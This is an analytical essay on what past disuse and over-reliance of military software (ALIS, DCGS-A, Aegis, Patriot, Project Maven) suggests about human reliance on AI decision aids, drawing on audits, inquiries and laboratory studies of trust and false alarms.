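# What legacy military automation disuse predicts for reliance on AI decision aids

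## What disuse means and how reliance is measured

A decision aid is software that offers a detection, a recommendation or a plan, which a person may accept, change or reject. Armed forces have used such software for decades, for example to label aircraft on radar as friendly or hostile and to set dates for replacing parts. Many newer aids use machine learning to do things such as mark vehicles in drone video or propose courses of action. Researchers call it disuse when people ignore, switch off or bypass an aid that would have helped them. Over-reliance is the opposite failure, in which people follow an aid further than its accuracy warrants. Both failures recur with older and newer aids. Which one to expect from soldiers and analysts who now receive machine-learning aids depends on what caused each failure in the past.

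Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage with AI, has supplied examples of both behaviours. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of reporter Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that special operators in Somalia found its first software useless and disconnected it. GZERO Media (2026) describes a later user, an Army artillery targeter and former sceptic, going through the detections with "Accept. Accept. Accept." Neither anecdote shows a mistake on its own, because it is sensible to disconnect useless software and to accept correct detections.

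### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley, two researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 they sorted people's dealings with automation under four headings:

- **Use** is an operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation.
- **Misuse** is over-reliance, which shows up as a failure to monitor the automation or as a biased decision.
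- **Disuse** is neglect or under-use.
- **Abuse** is the work of other people: designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, without due regard for what it does to the performance of the humans involved.

Parasuraman and Riley point out that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An operator who ignores an alarm may be responding reasonably to a decision that someone else made years earlier. Their main example is the false alarm, which they name as a common cause of disuse. False alarms often arise because whoever set the threshold did not consider how rare the target is. Suppose a detector scans 1,000 stretches of road, 10 of which hide a vehicle. It catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the empty stretches. Even with that accuracy, it produces about 50 false alarms and 9 real ones, and an operator who has driven out to check the first few dozen may well stop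 going.

Judging whether an aid is under-used requires a standard for when people should rely on it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses the standard of a rational decision maker, who relies on an aid when doing so will maximise gains or minimise losses. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in that situation, and misuse is relying on it when one's own judgment would do better. By this standard, the operators in Somalia engaged in disuse only if the detections would have helped them, and the fact that they turned the system off does not show whether they would have.

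Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automation. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) divide the resulting errors into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong directions from the system, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. They trace the bias to the user's experience and confidence, the design of the system, and the rules and training of the organisation around it.

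Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, apply the term more narrowly, only to cases where evidence against the automated cue was available. They cite a flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made the same error. A pilot who never looked at the other indicators would show what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, and one who looked and still followed the checklist would show the strong form. They also hold that errors made under an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept. If a reviewer has no time to consult the contrary evidence, the fault lies with whoever set the pace, which puts the case closer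 to abuse in the 1997 sense. The distinction matters in practice because training might correct a bias but will not give reviewers more time.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that it can occur even when people have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Disuse is a behaviour, and aversion is one possible explanation of it. A maintainer who abandons a program because it takes half an hour to load is disusing it, but may have no opinion about algorithms. Aversion and automation bias are also not two ends of one scale, where reducing the first produces the second, because the same analyst can reject a correct detection and accept a wrong one on the same day.

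### The software and its place in a targeting decision

Most of the older evidence concerns rule-based systems, which follow conditions their designers wrote. A maintenance program might call for a new part after a fixed number of flying hours. A radar program might label a track hostile if it is fast, on a certain heading and silent when interrogated. Even if the rule is bad, a user with the manual can find out which condition applied.

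In a machine-learning aid, the output comes from a model that engineers trained on data. For Maven's first demonstration, according to Kraus, a start-up received $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos, after which a white dot appeared on the screen whenever a specific object came into view. In this kind of training, nobody writes a rule for what the object looks like. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the examples, so the result on a new video depends on how closely it resembles the earlier ones. Bateman and Manson (2026) report in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* that Maven's models were poorly suited to snow and tanks early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the Americans gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the models overnight. A user of such an aid may therefore face a different pattern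 of errors from one day to the next, even though the screen looks the same.

The project's main product today is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and AI detections on a shared map and supports targeting and staff work. Developers later added language models. Bateman and Manson say these models speed up the process leading to a decision but do not find targets in images.

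Several steps separate a detection from a strike. GZERO Media places much of the software's contribution in the "find and fix" steps, in which staff notice a possible target and locate it before anyone authorises an attack. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson drew on her reporting in 2023 and 2024 to describe how the Maven Smart System was changing human roles. Its developers worked with a decision cycle that had humans at six points. Computers were replacing humans at three of these points, and the human role was becoming supervisory at one. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

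What "accept" means depends on the step at which a person does it, so any claim about reliance on an aid has to specify the step. At an early step, accepting may only pass a candidate target to the next person, who is supposed to examine it again. A careless click is less dangerous there, provided the next person does examine the target. If the next person assumes that the first one checked, the commander receives a target that two people approved without reviewing.

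### Uptake is a different quantity

Official figures on military AI mostly measure uptake, meaning how many people have a tool and open it. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, reports that every branch of the US military has the Maven Smart System, that it draws on more than 150 data feeds, and that NATO began using a version in spring 2025. These figures don't measure how users respond to the system's recommendations. By Kraus's account, Maven was already in use at more than 60 sites in 2018, while many potential users remained reluctant.

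Uptake can be high while reliance is low, and vice versa. The Maven Smart System merges data from many sources into one map and also runs AI over that data. An officer could open it every day for the map without ever acting on an AI detection, which would be full uptake with no reliance on the AI. A headquarters where only three people have accounts, and all three approve whatever appears, has low uptake and severe over-reliance.

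### Four outcomes of a recommendation

Measuring reliance requires knowing whether each recommendation was right and whether the user followed it, which gives four possible outcomes. Kahn and colleagues code their target identification experiment this way, using the labels in the table.

| | User follows it | User rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion (a form of disuse) |
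| **Recommendation is wrong** | Automation bias (over-reliance) | Correct rejection |

Organisations often record how many recommendations people accepted, but not whether those recommendations were right. A high acceptance rate does not by itself show rubber-stamping, meaning approval without a review that could have caught an error, because careful review can produce the same rate. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right, a reviewer who examines them all may accept exactly those 90. Another reviewer who accepts 90 without looking at any will, on average, accept 81 of the right ones and 9 of the 10 wrong ones.

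| | Reviewer who checks | Reviewer who does not look (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 90 | 81 |
| Right, rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong, accepted | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 1 |
| **Approval rate** | **90%** | **90%** |

Both logs show a 90 per cent approval rate. An observer can tell the reviewers apart only by calculating separate approval rates for right and wrong recommendations. The careful reviewer accepts all of the right ones and none of the wrong ones, while the other, who rejects ten of the 100 at random, accepts 90 per cent of each. If the two rates are equal, the review adds no information, whatever the overall approval rate. Random rejections can make a reviewer look conscientious while making the decisions worse. Accepting all 100 recommendations would produce 90 correct decisions, whereas rejecting ten at random produces 82 on average.

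This calculation weights both kinds of error equally, which few commanders would do. Suppose that approving a wrong recommendation does *c* times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A reviewer who cannot check anything, and knows only that the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, minimises expected harm by accepting its recommendations as long as 0.1 × *c* is less than 0.9, which means *c* is below 9. If a strike on the wrong building is more than nine times as bad as a missed target, that reviewer should reject every recommendation. This would look like extreme algorithm aversion to an observer who counts only errors, but it is not disuse by the standard of the rational decision maker.

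Splitting the rate also requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters know because they planted the errors, but after a real strike the truth may emerge late or never. The problem worsens as aids improve. If an aid is right 99 times in 100, a commander could watch a reviewer for weeks without learning whether that reviewer would catch a wrong recommendation. One way to address this is to add recommendations with known errors to the queue, though a planted error could escape into operations.

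Even a full count of the four outcomes measures agreement, which is not quite reliance, since someone who approves a wrong detection might have made the same mistake unaided. Kahn and colleagues therefore ask for the person's own answer first, then show the advice and allow a change. A switch is then good evidence that the advice had an effect, although the switching rate alone doesn't measure whether the advice was right. The absence of a switch is harder to interpret. As they acknowledge, a person who keeps the first answer may distrust the algorithm or may just feel sure. Neither their design nor the table above covers errors of omission, because when the aid misses a target, there is no recommendation to accept or reject.

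The procedure used to measure reliance can determine whether a study finds over-reliance or disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues describe studies in which participants looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one study, participants saw an automated aid's answer before giving their own. Their error rate, estimated with signal detection theory, was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so they erred more by following it than by ignoring it, which suggests over-reliance. This held whether the aid was 60, 75 or 90 per cent accurate. In a second set of studies, participants saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end they chose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or on the aid's, and 81 per cent chose their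 own, even among those who had just learned that the aid had done far better. This suggests disuse, but the results are not directly comparable, because a single choice about a reward differs from 200 judgments about photographs.

An old pattern of reliance predicts a new one only where its cause is still present, so generalizations such as "soldiers ignored the old software" or "people defer to computers" are a weak basis for a forecast. If radar crews stopped heeding warnings because most were false, they should also ignore a machine-learning detector with as many false alarms, even though it works differently. If the new detector has few false alarms, the crews' past behavior gives no reason to expect them to ignore it. The same reasoning applies to the effort an aid demands, the training and orders that come with it, how easily users can check its output, and how quickly its recommendations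 arrive.

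## What users of older military systems rejected, and what they did instead

The two best-documented cases of American military personnel rejecting their own software are ALIS and DCGS-A. F-35 squadrons use ALIS, the Autonomic Logistics Information System, to maintain their aircraft and clear them for flight. The Army issued DCGS-A, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army, to its intelligence analysts in Afghanistan. Both systems drew complaints for years, but users responded differently, partly because analysts could leave their DCGS-A workstations switched off, while squadrons could not fly the F-35 without dealing with ALIS somehow.

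### ALIS and the missing parts records

ALIS combines more than 65 applications for maintenance, supply, training and mission planning. Certain F-35 parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining hours. Most of the trouble came from the F-35 policy that clears an aircraft for flight only when ALIS holds the records for its installed parts. If a record is missing or corrupt, ALIS signals that the aircraft should stay on the ground, whatever the condition of the part.

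The fullest account of how squadrons dealt with this rule is *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, which visited five of the ten American F-35 sites. At all five, users told the auditors that records were often wrong, corrupt or missing, and that ALIS often grounded aircraft that maintainers knew to be safe. One site had between zero and 400 record problems a week over six months in 2019. The rule worked as designed, but much of the trouble began before anyone opened the software, because the supply chain did not provide the data the rule needed. GAO cites a finding by the Pentagon's inspector general that 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered to one site in June 2018 arrived without electronic records.

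A maintainer who had a sound part but no record for it could file a request with the contractor, Lockheed Martin, and wait, sometimes for months. One site lost 9,262 hours in a year, or 9 per cent of its possible flight hours, to unresolved requests that mostly concerned parts records. Squadron leaders could instead accept the risk and fly. Users at the site with up to 400 problems a week said their leaders commonly released aircraft with more than 20 wrong or missing records. The practice varied by site and by type of part. One commander generally made his maintainers fix the data first, but told GAO that in wartime his squadron would accept the risk of flying with wrong or missing records. His opinion of the software would presumably be the same in wartime, but leaving a usable fighter on the ground would have more serious consequences.

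Users at all five sites also tracked information outside ALIS that it should have captured automatically, such as inspection deadlines. Nobody required them to, but they did not always trust the data in the system. Users at one site estimated that this tracking took them 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year. At about 2,000 working hours per person, that is the full-time work of two and a half to five people, and GAO heard that it took maintainers away from other work on the aircraft. It also carried a risk of error, since someone copying deadlines into a spreadsheet can overlook one. Users at one site reported that improvements to ALIS included easier export of maintenance data to an external spreadsheet, which also made it easier to work outside the system.

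ALIS includes a Training Management System, meant to track qualifications and help assign people to tasks. Users at all five sites told GAO they were not using it for its intended purpose, and those at four had gone back to older systems. In January 2018, an Air Force command issued a memorandum allowing some squadrons to go back because the application created an unacceptable amount of work.

Much of this does not meet the definition of disuse. A maintainer who has inspected a part and overrides a grounding alert caused by a missing file is correctly rejecting the alert. But the same habit can spread to alerts nobody has checked. Users warned GAO that squadrons that continually ignored false alerts might ignore a genuine one, and Maurer (2020), a GAO director, repeated the warning in her testimony to Congress, *F-35 Sustainment*.

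ALIS's error rate is harder to establish. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said* reports that Representative Michael Turner, after visiting maintainers at Eglin Air Force Base, told a hearing that the system had an 80 per cent false-positive rate. That figure is second-hand, and Turner did not explain what it was a percentage of. The Navy's acquisition chief, Sean Stackley, called false positives a very real concern.

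Overriding ALIS also made its problems harder to measure. Two sites that had begun recording the flight time lost to ALIS problems put it at 2 per cent and 0.5 per cent of possible flight hours. Officials at both sites told GAO that these figures were incomplete because they left out every time a commander overrode ALIS and flew anyway. By this measure, a squadron that overrides ALIS every day would appear to have less trouble with it than one that follows it.

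### Where the replacement stands in 2026

In 2020 the Pentagon announced that it would replace ALIS with ODIN, the Operational Data Integrated Network. The F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the aircraft for all the services, and its partners started with the hardware, installing the first 14 sets of new computers at sites in the United States and Europe from July 2021. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found that ODIN hardware was spreading across the fleet but still running ALIS software. Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025* reports that the program office postponed the first release of the new software.

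The move from ALIS to ODIN was still incomplete in 2026. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, its review of fiscal year 2025, describes ALIS as the system that tracks maintenance and ODIN as its replacement. It also advises the program to confirm security fixes in ALIS before moving ALIS software to ODIN. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026), a $47.6 million order announced in February 2026 covers work on both systems, including the transition, and should be complete by December 2026. The new hardware weighs about 140 pounds, while an ALIS server can weigh more than 800, and it runs the ALIS software about twice as fast.

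In April 2026 the Pentagon gave GAO documents showing that it now had performance targets for ODIN, including how quickly a user can complete certain maintenance tasks. GAO had first asked for such targets in 2014. They should help with the complaint that the system was slow, but not with the complaint that its records were wrong, because a faster system would still lack any record that nobody created. *Pentagon Still Cannot Account for Billions of Dollars in F-35 Spare Parts* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a GAO finding from November 2026 that more than 17,000 F-35 parts, worth at least $1.3 billion, were missing from official records. Those are inventory records rather than the electronic logs that ground aircraft, but the finding suggests that the supply chain still loses track of parts.

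Fleet readiness alone does not show whether ODIN has helped. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. GAO points to a lack of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors, either of which could cause such a fall even if the software were perfect.

### DCGS-A and the requests for Palantir

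The Army built DCGS-A to give intelligence analysts one system that drew on more than 600 sources, from drones to ground sensors. Much of it was databases, search tools and maps, so only parts of it are strictly decision aids. DOT&E evaluated it in 2012 and judged it not effective, not suitable and not survivable. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016), a report on a later version, explains one of the original faults. The tools for combining intelligence were available only on the Top Secret network. Analysts with Secret information had to send it to that network through a security gateway, work on it there, and send the result back through the gateway before sharing it with other command systems. The system also had a major failure about every 16 hours.

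The system took a long time to learn. A restricted GAO report, quoted in the Washington Times (2013), put basic training at 80 hours and described the system as difficult to operate because users had to handle so many components and screens. *ABORT, RETRY, FAIL?* (Burke, King and Smith, 2013), written by three serving Army officers, added that high turnover left units constantly short of trained operators.

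An internal memo from November 2013 gives the most direct account of what units in Afghanistan did about problems with DCGS-A, the Army's intelligence system. *Military.com* reported in *Army Units in Afghanistan Slam Intel System* (2014) that five units, with 613 workstations between them, had met a general to discuss the system. The 130th Engineer Brigade said that it lost three to five days a month to system problems and that upgrades erased its data. Soldiers in the 101st, an air assault division, arrived with little idea of how DCGS-A fitted into their work and spent their time on security duties and Microsoft PowerPoint. The division made its maps mostly in ArcGIS, a commercial product, and rarely used the official tool for linking people and events. Burke and colleagues describe other analysts who typed data by hand into Excel and PowerPoint because the Army's systems exchanged information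 so badly and senior commanders wanted slides.

Some of the equipment sat idle. *US Army leaders defend flawed intelligence system* (Dilanian, 2014) quotes Representative Duncan Hunter, who had visited troops in eastern Afghanistan, as saying the system was "shut down in the corner, piled with books and papers". Hunter's description alone would be weak evidence because he was the program's most persistent critic in Congress, but the 130th's own comments support it. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the brigade used DCGS-A only to search classified files, that its workstation "was never utilized", and that the brigade used Google Earth and Palantir instead.

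Palantir, then a young Silicon Valley company, made software that combined records such as phone calls, fingerprints and bomb reports and mapped them within seconds. Units asked for it by name, including a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division. Emails that Dilanian obtained show that the brigade found the Army system inadequate and requested Palantir after two roadside bombs killed six of its men in April and May 2012. US Special Operations Command and the Marine Corps had already chosen to field it, according to *Special Forces, Marines Embrace Palantir Software* (2013).

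Units kept requesting Palantir after the Army had begun to repair its own system. Dilanian (2015), in *Is bureaucratic red tape hindering how special ops can do its job?*, reported that six Army special operations units asked for it within four months, while officials tried to make them use the government's software. Fox News reported from the same records that two of the six requests succeeded and Special Operations Command blocked the other four.

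Replying for the Army, Major General Harold Greene estimated that Palantir performed 8 to 10 per cent of the functions required of DCGS-A, and said that soldiers were already using it in Afghanistan. Burke and colleagues, who harshly criticised DCGS-A, agreed that Palantir could never fully replace it. Sergeant Shiladitho Deb, an analyst who appeared on television beside Greene, said that DCGS-A had worked for him in Afghanistan and had helped his unit capture important targets.

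Even if Greene's figure is accurate, it doesn't refute the complaint, because it counts functions without regard to how often analysts use them. If Palantir covered the tenth that an analyst needed every hour, that analyst would hardly miss the other nine tenths. The units in the 2013 memo said they used only a fraction of the applications in DCGS-A. The comparison with Palantir was also a little unfair to the Army, though, since a program that does less is usually easier to learn.

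The Army's better argument was that Palantir made intelligence harder to share. Colonel Charles Wells, who managed the program, objected that Palantir organised its data differently from DCGS-A and the wider intelligence community. An analyst who switched might work faster but make the results harder for others to find. Special Operations Command had built a convenient way to move data between the two systems, so the problem could be solved, but at the time the Army could bring Palantir data into DCGS-A only by hand. The need to share could also favour Palantir. The targeting cell of the 101st used it partly because the brigades below it already did.

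DOT&E's second major test, in May 2015, shows how much improved software and training could change the result. The testers rated the new version operationally effective, and the brigade commander said it helped produce useful intelligence in hours instead of days or weeks. His unit had received far more preparation than usual, roughly what an average unit would get in 18 to 24 months. Even so, users gave the system between 49 and 50 points on a standard 100-point usability scale, where commercial industry regards 70 as acceptable. Scores were statistically identical across three rounds of surveys, so there was no sign that users' opinions of the system improved with practice.

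Several groups in that test still found substitutes:

- Analysts of human intelligence, meaning information from people, lost about 130 hours of work in two incidents when a new tool failed during the pilot phase. They asked permission to use a separate reporting system and a simpler tool instead, and saw little need for the extra functions they were giving up.
- Some battalion analysts tracked the battle with pencil and paper and updated the databases after the fighting ended, because they could not do both at once.
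- The weather officer went to an Air Force website after noticing that the forecasts in DCGS-A were wrong. Contractors later found that the tool accepted only four-letter station codes, while the Air Force sent codes of three letters.

Some complaints arose from how units used the software. Battalion analysts were frustrated that synchronising their databases could take hours. DOT&E later found that they had been using the slowest of four available methods, and that a two-hour transfer could have taken 15 minutes. Users had no way to tell whether the system or their procedure was slow, and they blamed the system. Brigade staff were enthusiastic about the same software that battalion staff found unhelpful in a fight, although the two groups scored its usability about equally. DOT&E suggests that workload explains some of the difference.

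The users who rejected DCGS-A campaigned for another program, from the firm that later built the Maven Smart System, so the dispute is poor evidence that soldiers dislike automation. The campaign also reached the courts. Fortune's *Trump, Palantir, and the Battle to Clean Up a Huge Army Procurement* (2017) recounts how a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to reverse course on a major procurement shortly before the 2016 election.

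In 2012 and 2013, these users praised Palantir's software for finding and displaying evidence quickly, but analysts still had to decide what the evidence meant. The users' enthusiasm is a reason to expect high uptake of software that is quick and easy to learn. It offers almost no information about whether they would check a machine's conclusions, so it does not follow that they would approve whatever Palantir's later software recommended.

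### Two combat cases

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, partly supports the view that the crew rejected correct data from a computer. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. One also reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport Flight 655 had just left. Fogarty attributed the misreading to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

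Aegis showed altitude as a number on a small display, and an operator had to compare successive numbers to see that the aircraft was climbing. It did not recommend holding fire, so nobody rejected such a recommendation. The captain acted on what his crew told him aloud. The crew disregarded correct data in the sense that the data were available and did not affect the decision, which is quite different from algorithm aversion.

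Patriot air defence crews made the opposite error during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad, the battery received no identification signal from the aircraft, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

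Patriot's classification rules and the ALIS rule for grounding aircraft both applied fixed conditions to incomplete data and produced definite but wrong answers. F-35 maintainers, who could walk over to the aircraft and look at the part, routinely overrode the ALIS rule. The Patriot crew acted on their system's classification. They could not see the Tornado, and their training gave them little reason to doubt the label on the screen.

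### How representative the record is

Almost everything above comes from people whose job was to investigate a problem. GAO visited the F-35 sites after members of Congress asked it to look into users' concerns. Boards of inquiry meet after someone has died. Many of the documents about DCGS-A became public during a fight over its budget, and The Washington Times (2016) reported that Hunter regularly received leaked memos. The newspaper was itself accused, in an Army National Guard email, of lobbying for Palantir.

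This kind of selection can badly distort a record. Suppose users reject 20 of 100 military software systems, and auditors examine 15 of the rejected systems but only 5 of the accepted ones, because complaints attract audits. Even if every audit is accurate, a reader would see a rejection rate of 75 per cent instead of the true 20 per cent. The real numbers for military software are unknown, so nobody can correct for the effect, and the older record cannot support a claim about how often soldiers reject the systems they receive.

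Audits can also omit user behaviour. In 2014 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Global Combat Support System-Army (GCSS-Army), which handles the Army's supply and maintenance records, did not comply with Treasury and Pentagon rules for financial reporting. That is a serious fault in an accounting system, but it does not show whether supply sergeants trusted the stock figures on the screen or kept separate lists, so the audit is not evidence that soldiers rejected GCSS-Army.

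DOT&E's evaluations are less vulnerable to this problem, because the Pentagon requires operational tests of major systems whether or not anyone has complained. DCGS-A failed one in 2012 and passed another, with reservations, in 2015. GAO also recorded improvements in ALIS, including faster processing at all five sites. But GAO chose those sites to cover all the services and several kinds of base, and its most striking numbers, the 400 record problems a week and the 10,000 hours of manual tracking, are the upper ends of ranges that users at single sites gave, so it would be a mistake to multiply them across the fleet.

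Selection also keeps cases out of the record. Investigators rarely hear about an override that turned out well or a private spreadsheet that nobody mentioned, and they are even less likely to hear about a crew that followed a wrong recommendation without consequences. The published cases of over-reliance are therefore mostly disasters, and those of disuse are mostly complaints. Comparing the number of each would reveal more about what prompts an investigation than about what soldiers usually do.

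Users did accept some systems, although fewer reports cover them. Burke and colleagues mention TIGR, a program for sharing information about patrols, whose simple interface soldiers took to quickly. A more demanding example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to operational F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then hands back control. The Air Force credits it with saving several pilots, including one who had lost consciousness.

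Pilots had reason to be wary of software that takes the controls close to the ground. In a 2016 case study of Air Force test pilots, Lyons and colleagues found that trust in the system depended heavily on the absence of nuisance activations. The designers had set it to act only after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. Trust also depended on the recovery resembling what a pilot would have done, and on training that let pilots see the system work before they needed it. Pilots could override the system at any time.

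The example is a limited guide to targeting software. The collision system acts by itself instead of recommending an action for someone to approve, and a pilot learns within seconds whether an activation was necessary, while an analyst who approves a target may never find out whether the decision was right. Still, pilots came to accept automation with far more authority than ALIS or DCGS-A ever had, which makes it hard to blame the earlier rejections on military culture alone.

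How users responded to a bad system depended a good deal on their alternatives. Analysts in Afghanistan could open another program, but F-35 maintainers had no other program that could clear an aircraft, so they kept a second set of records or asked a commander to accept the risk. A single unit could fit several of the table's categories at once.

| Response | What users did | Main cause | Cost or risk |
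|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignore** | The 130th Engineer Brigade left its DCGS-A workstation unused | Crashes, lost data and complexity | The unit loses any function that would have helped |
| **Duplicate** | F-35 squadrons tracked inspections in spreadsheets; battalion analysts followed the battle on paper | Distrust of ALIS data; no time to update DCGS-A during a fight | Extra labour, copying errors and official records that lag behind events |
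| **Replace** | Units requested Palantir; F-35 users returned to older training software | A substitute that was easier to use and covered the functions they needed | Data that other units may not be able to find or use |
| **Override** | Squadron leaders flew aircraft that ALIS signalled to ground | Missing records for parts that maintainers knew to be sound | A habit of dismissing alerts, which may extend to a genuine one |

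## How errors and accuracy change users' trust

F-35 maintainers learned to dismiss ALIS's grounding alerts because they could look at the part and see that the alert was false. Researchers have studied this kind of learning in the laboratory for decades by setting an aid's error rate and recording how people use it. Their results explain fairly well why users stop responding to an aid that is often wrong. They also suggest a danger with aids that are almost always right, which give users little reason to keep checking.

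### How a user learns from an error

A new user starts with some expectation of how reliable the aid will be, which may come from a trainer, a commander or experience with other software. When the aid produces an output, the user acts on it, ignores it or checks it. If the user then learns whether the output was right, they raise or lower their expectation and pay more or less attention to the next output.

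Users' trust can fail to adjust to an aid's accuracy when they don't find out whether it was right. An operator who ignores an alert usually never learns whether it was true, so someone who has given up on an aid may not notice that its developers have fixed it. Users who accept all of an aid's output without checking may not learn of an error until it has consequences.

Errors also seem to change behaviour more than successes do. *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation (Schuler, 2024), reviews an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) in which people classified simulated underwater vessels with the help of an automated aid. The aid was right either 55 or 95 per cent of the time, and its accuracy changed partway through. People slowly used the aid more when it improved, but their behaviour changed more when it got worse. In a follow-up a year later, participants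 under-used the aid at first and were slow to adjust. If soldiers learn the same way, an aid that performs badly in its first month could need to perform well for much longer to regain their trust.

### Acting on an alert and relaxing without one

When an aid that watches for targets raises an alert, the user can act, and when it is silent, the user can relax and do something else. In 2001, Meyer, a human factors researcher, named the first behaviour compliance and the second reliance, which gives "reliance" a narrower meaning than it usually has.

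False alarms should make analysts less willing to act on alerts. An analyst who responds to several and finds nothing will respond more slowly to the next one, or not at all. Misses should make analysts less willing to assume that the road is empty when there is no alert. An analyst who discovers a vehicle that the aid overlooked has to go back to watching the video, which takes time from the other work the aid was supposed to make possible.

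Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two effects are really separate. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge for system failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Each student completed 80 trials after some practice, and half of the trials contained a failure. One group worked without an aid and another had a perfect one. The two remaining groups had aids that were right in 60 per cent of trials but erred in opposite directions:

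| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the aid caught, out of 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms, in 40 trials without a failure | 32 | 0 |
| How often users acted on true alerts | 93% | 100% |
| How often users acted on false alarms | 35% | None occurred |
| How often users caught failures the aid missed | None occurred | 95% |

The students whose aid missed failures acted on every true alert and caught nearly all the failures it missed by watching the gauge themselves, which fits the simple account. False alarms did more harm than that account predicts. Students whose aid gave false alarms steered worse than those with the perfect aid even in trials where no alert sounded and nothing was wrong, apparently because they were watching the gauge when they didn't need to. Frequent false alarms may also make people distrust an aid when it is silent.

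Each group had only about eight students, and the difference in steering between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant. Dixon and colleagues also told participants beforehand which kind of error to expect, so the experiment shows more about how people use knowledge of an aid's errors than about how they gain it.

Other experiments disagree about which error does more harm. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked participants' eyes during simulated drone missions and found the simpler pattern, in which misses drew attention away from ground surveillance and false alarms delayed the shift of attention after an alert. In a simulated chemical plant, Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that people were more sensitive to misses. According to Schuler, the share of true alerts had to fall from 90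 to 70 per cent before participants cut their unchecked acceptance of alerts by roughly 25 per cent. Their willingness to relax fell by the same amount when the share of correct silences fell from 98 to 93 per cent.

### How many alerts are true

The earlier example of vehicles hidden along a road showed that even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alerts when targets are rare. A short formula gives the share that are true. If *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *h* the share of targets the aid detects, and *f* the share of other objects it wrongly flags, then:

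share of alerts that are true = (*p* × *h*) ÷ (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose an aid scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, and finds 90 of the launchers. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles, it raises 495 false alerts, and only about 15 per cent of its 585 alerts are true. If developers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, the aid still finds 90 launchers but raises only about 10 false alerts. About 90 per cent of its alerts are then true, so using it would be a very different experience.

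Overall accuracy makes this difference look modest, since the first version classifies 95 per cent of the vehicles correctly and the second 99.8 per cent. A program that never raised an alert would be right about 99 per cent of the vehicles but find no launchers.

The share of alerts that are true also depends on where the aid is used. If the first version scans an armoured column in which 1,000 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, it raises 900 true alerts and 450 false ones, so two thirds of its alerts are true. Crews in different areas could form opposite opinions of the same software and each be right about their own area.

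Luck also affects early opinions. If errors occur independently, nearly one in five users of the version whose alerts are true 15 per cent of the time would see ten false alerts before the first true one. With the version whose alerts are true 90 per cent of the time, about a third of users would see no false alert among their first ten, and some might conclude that it makes no mistakes.

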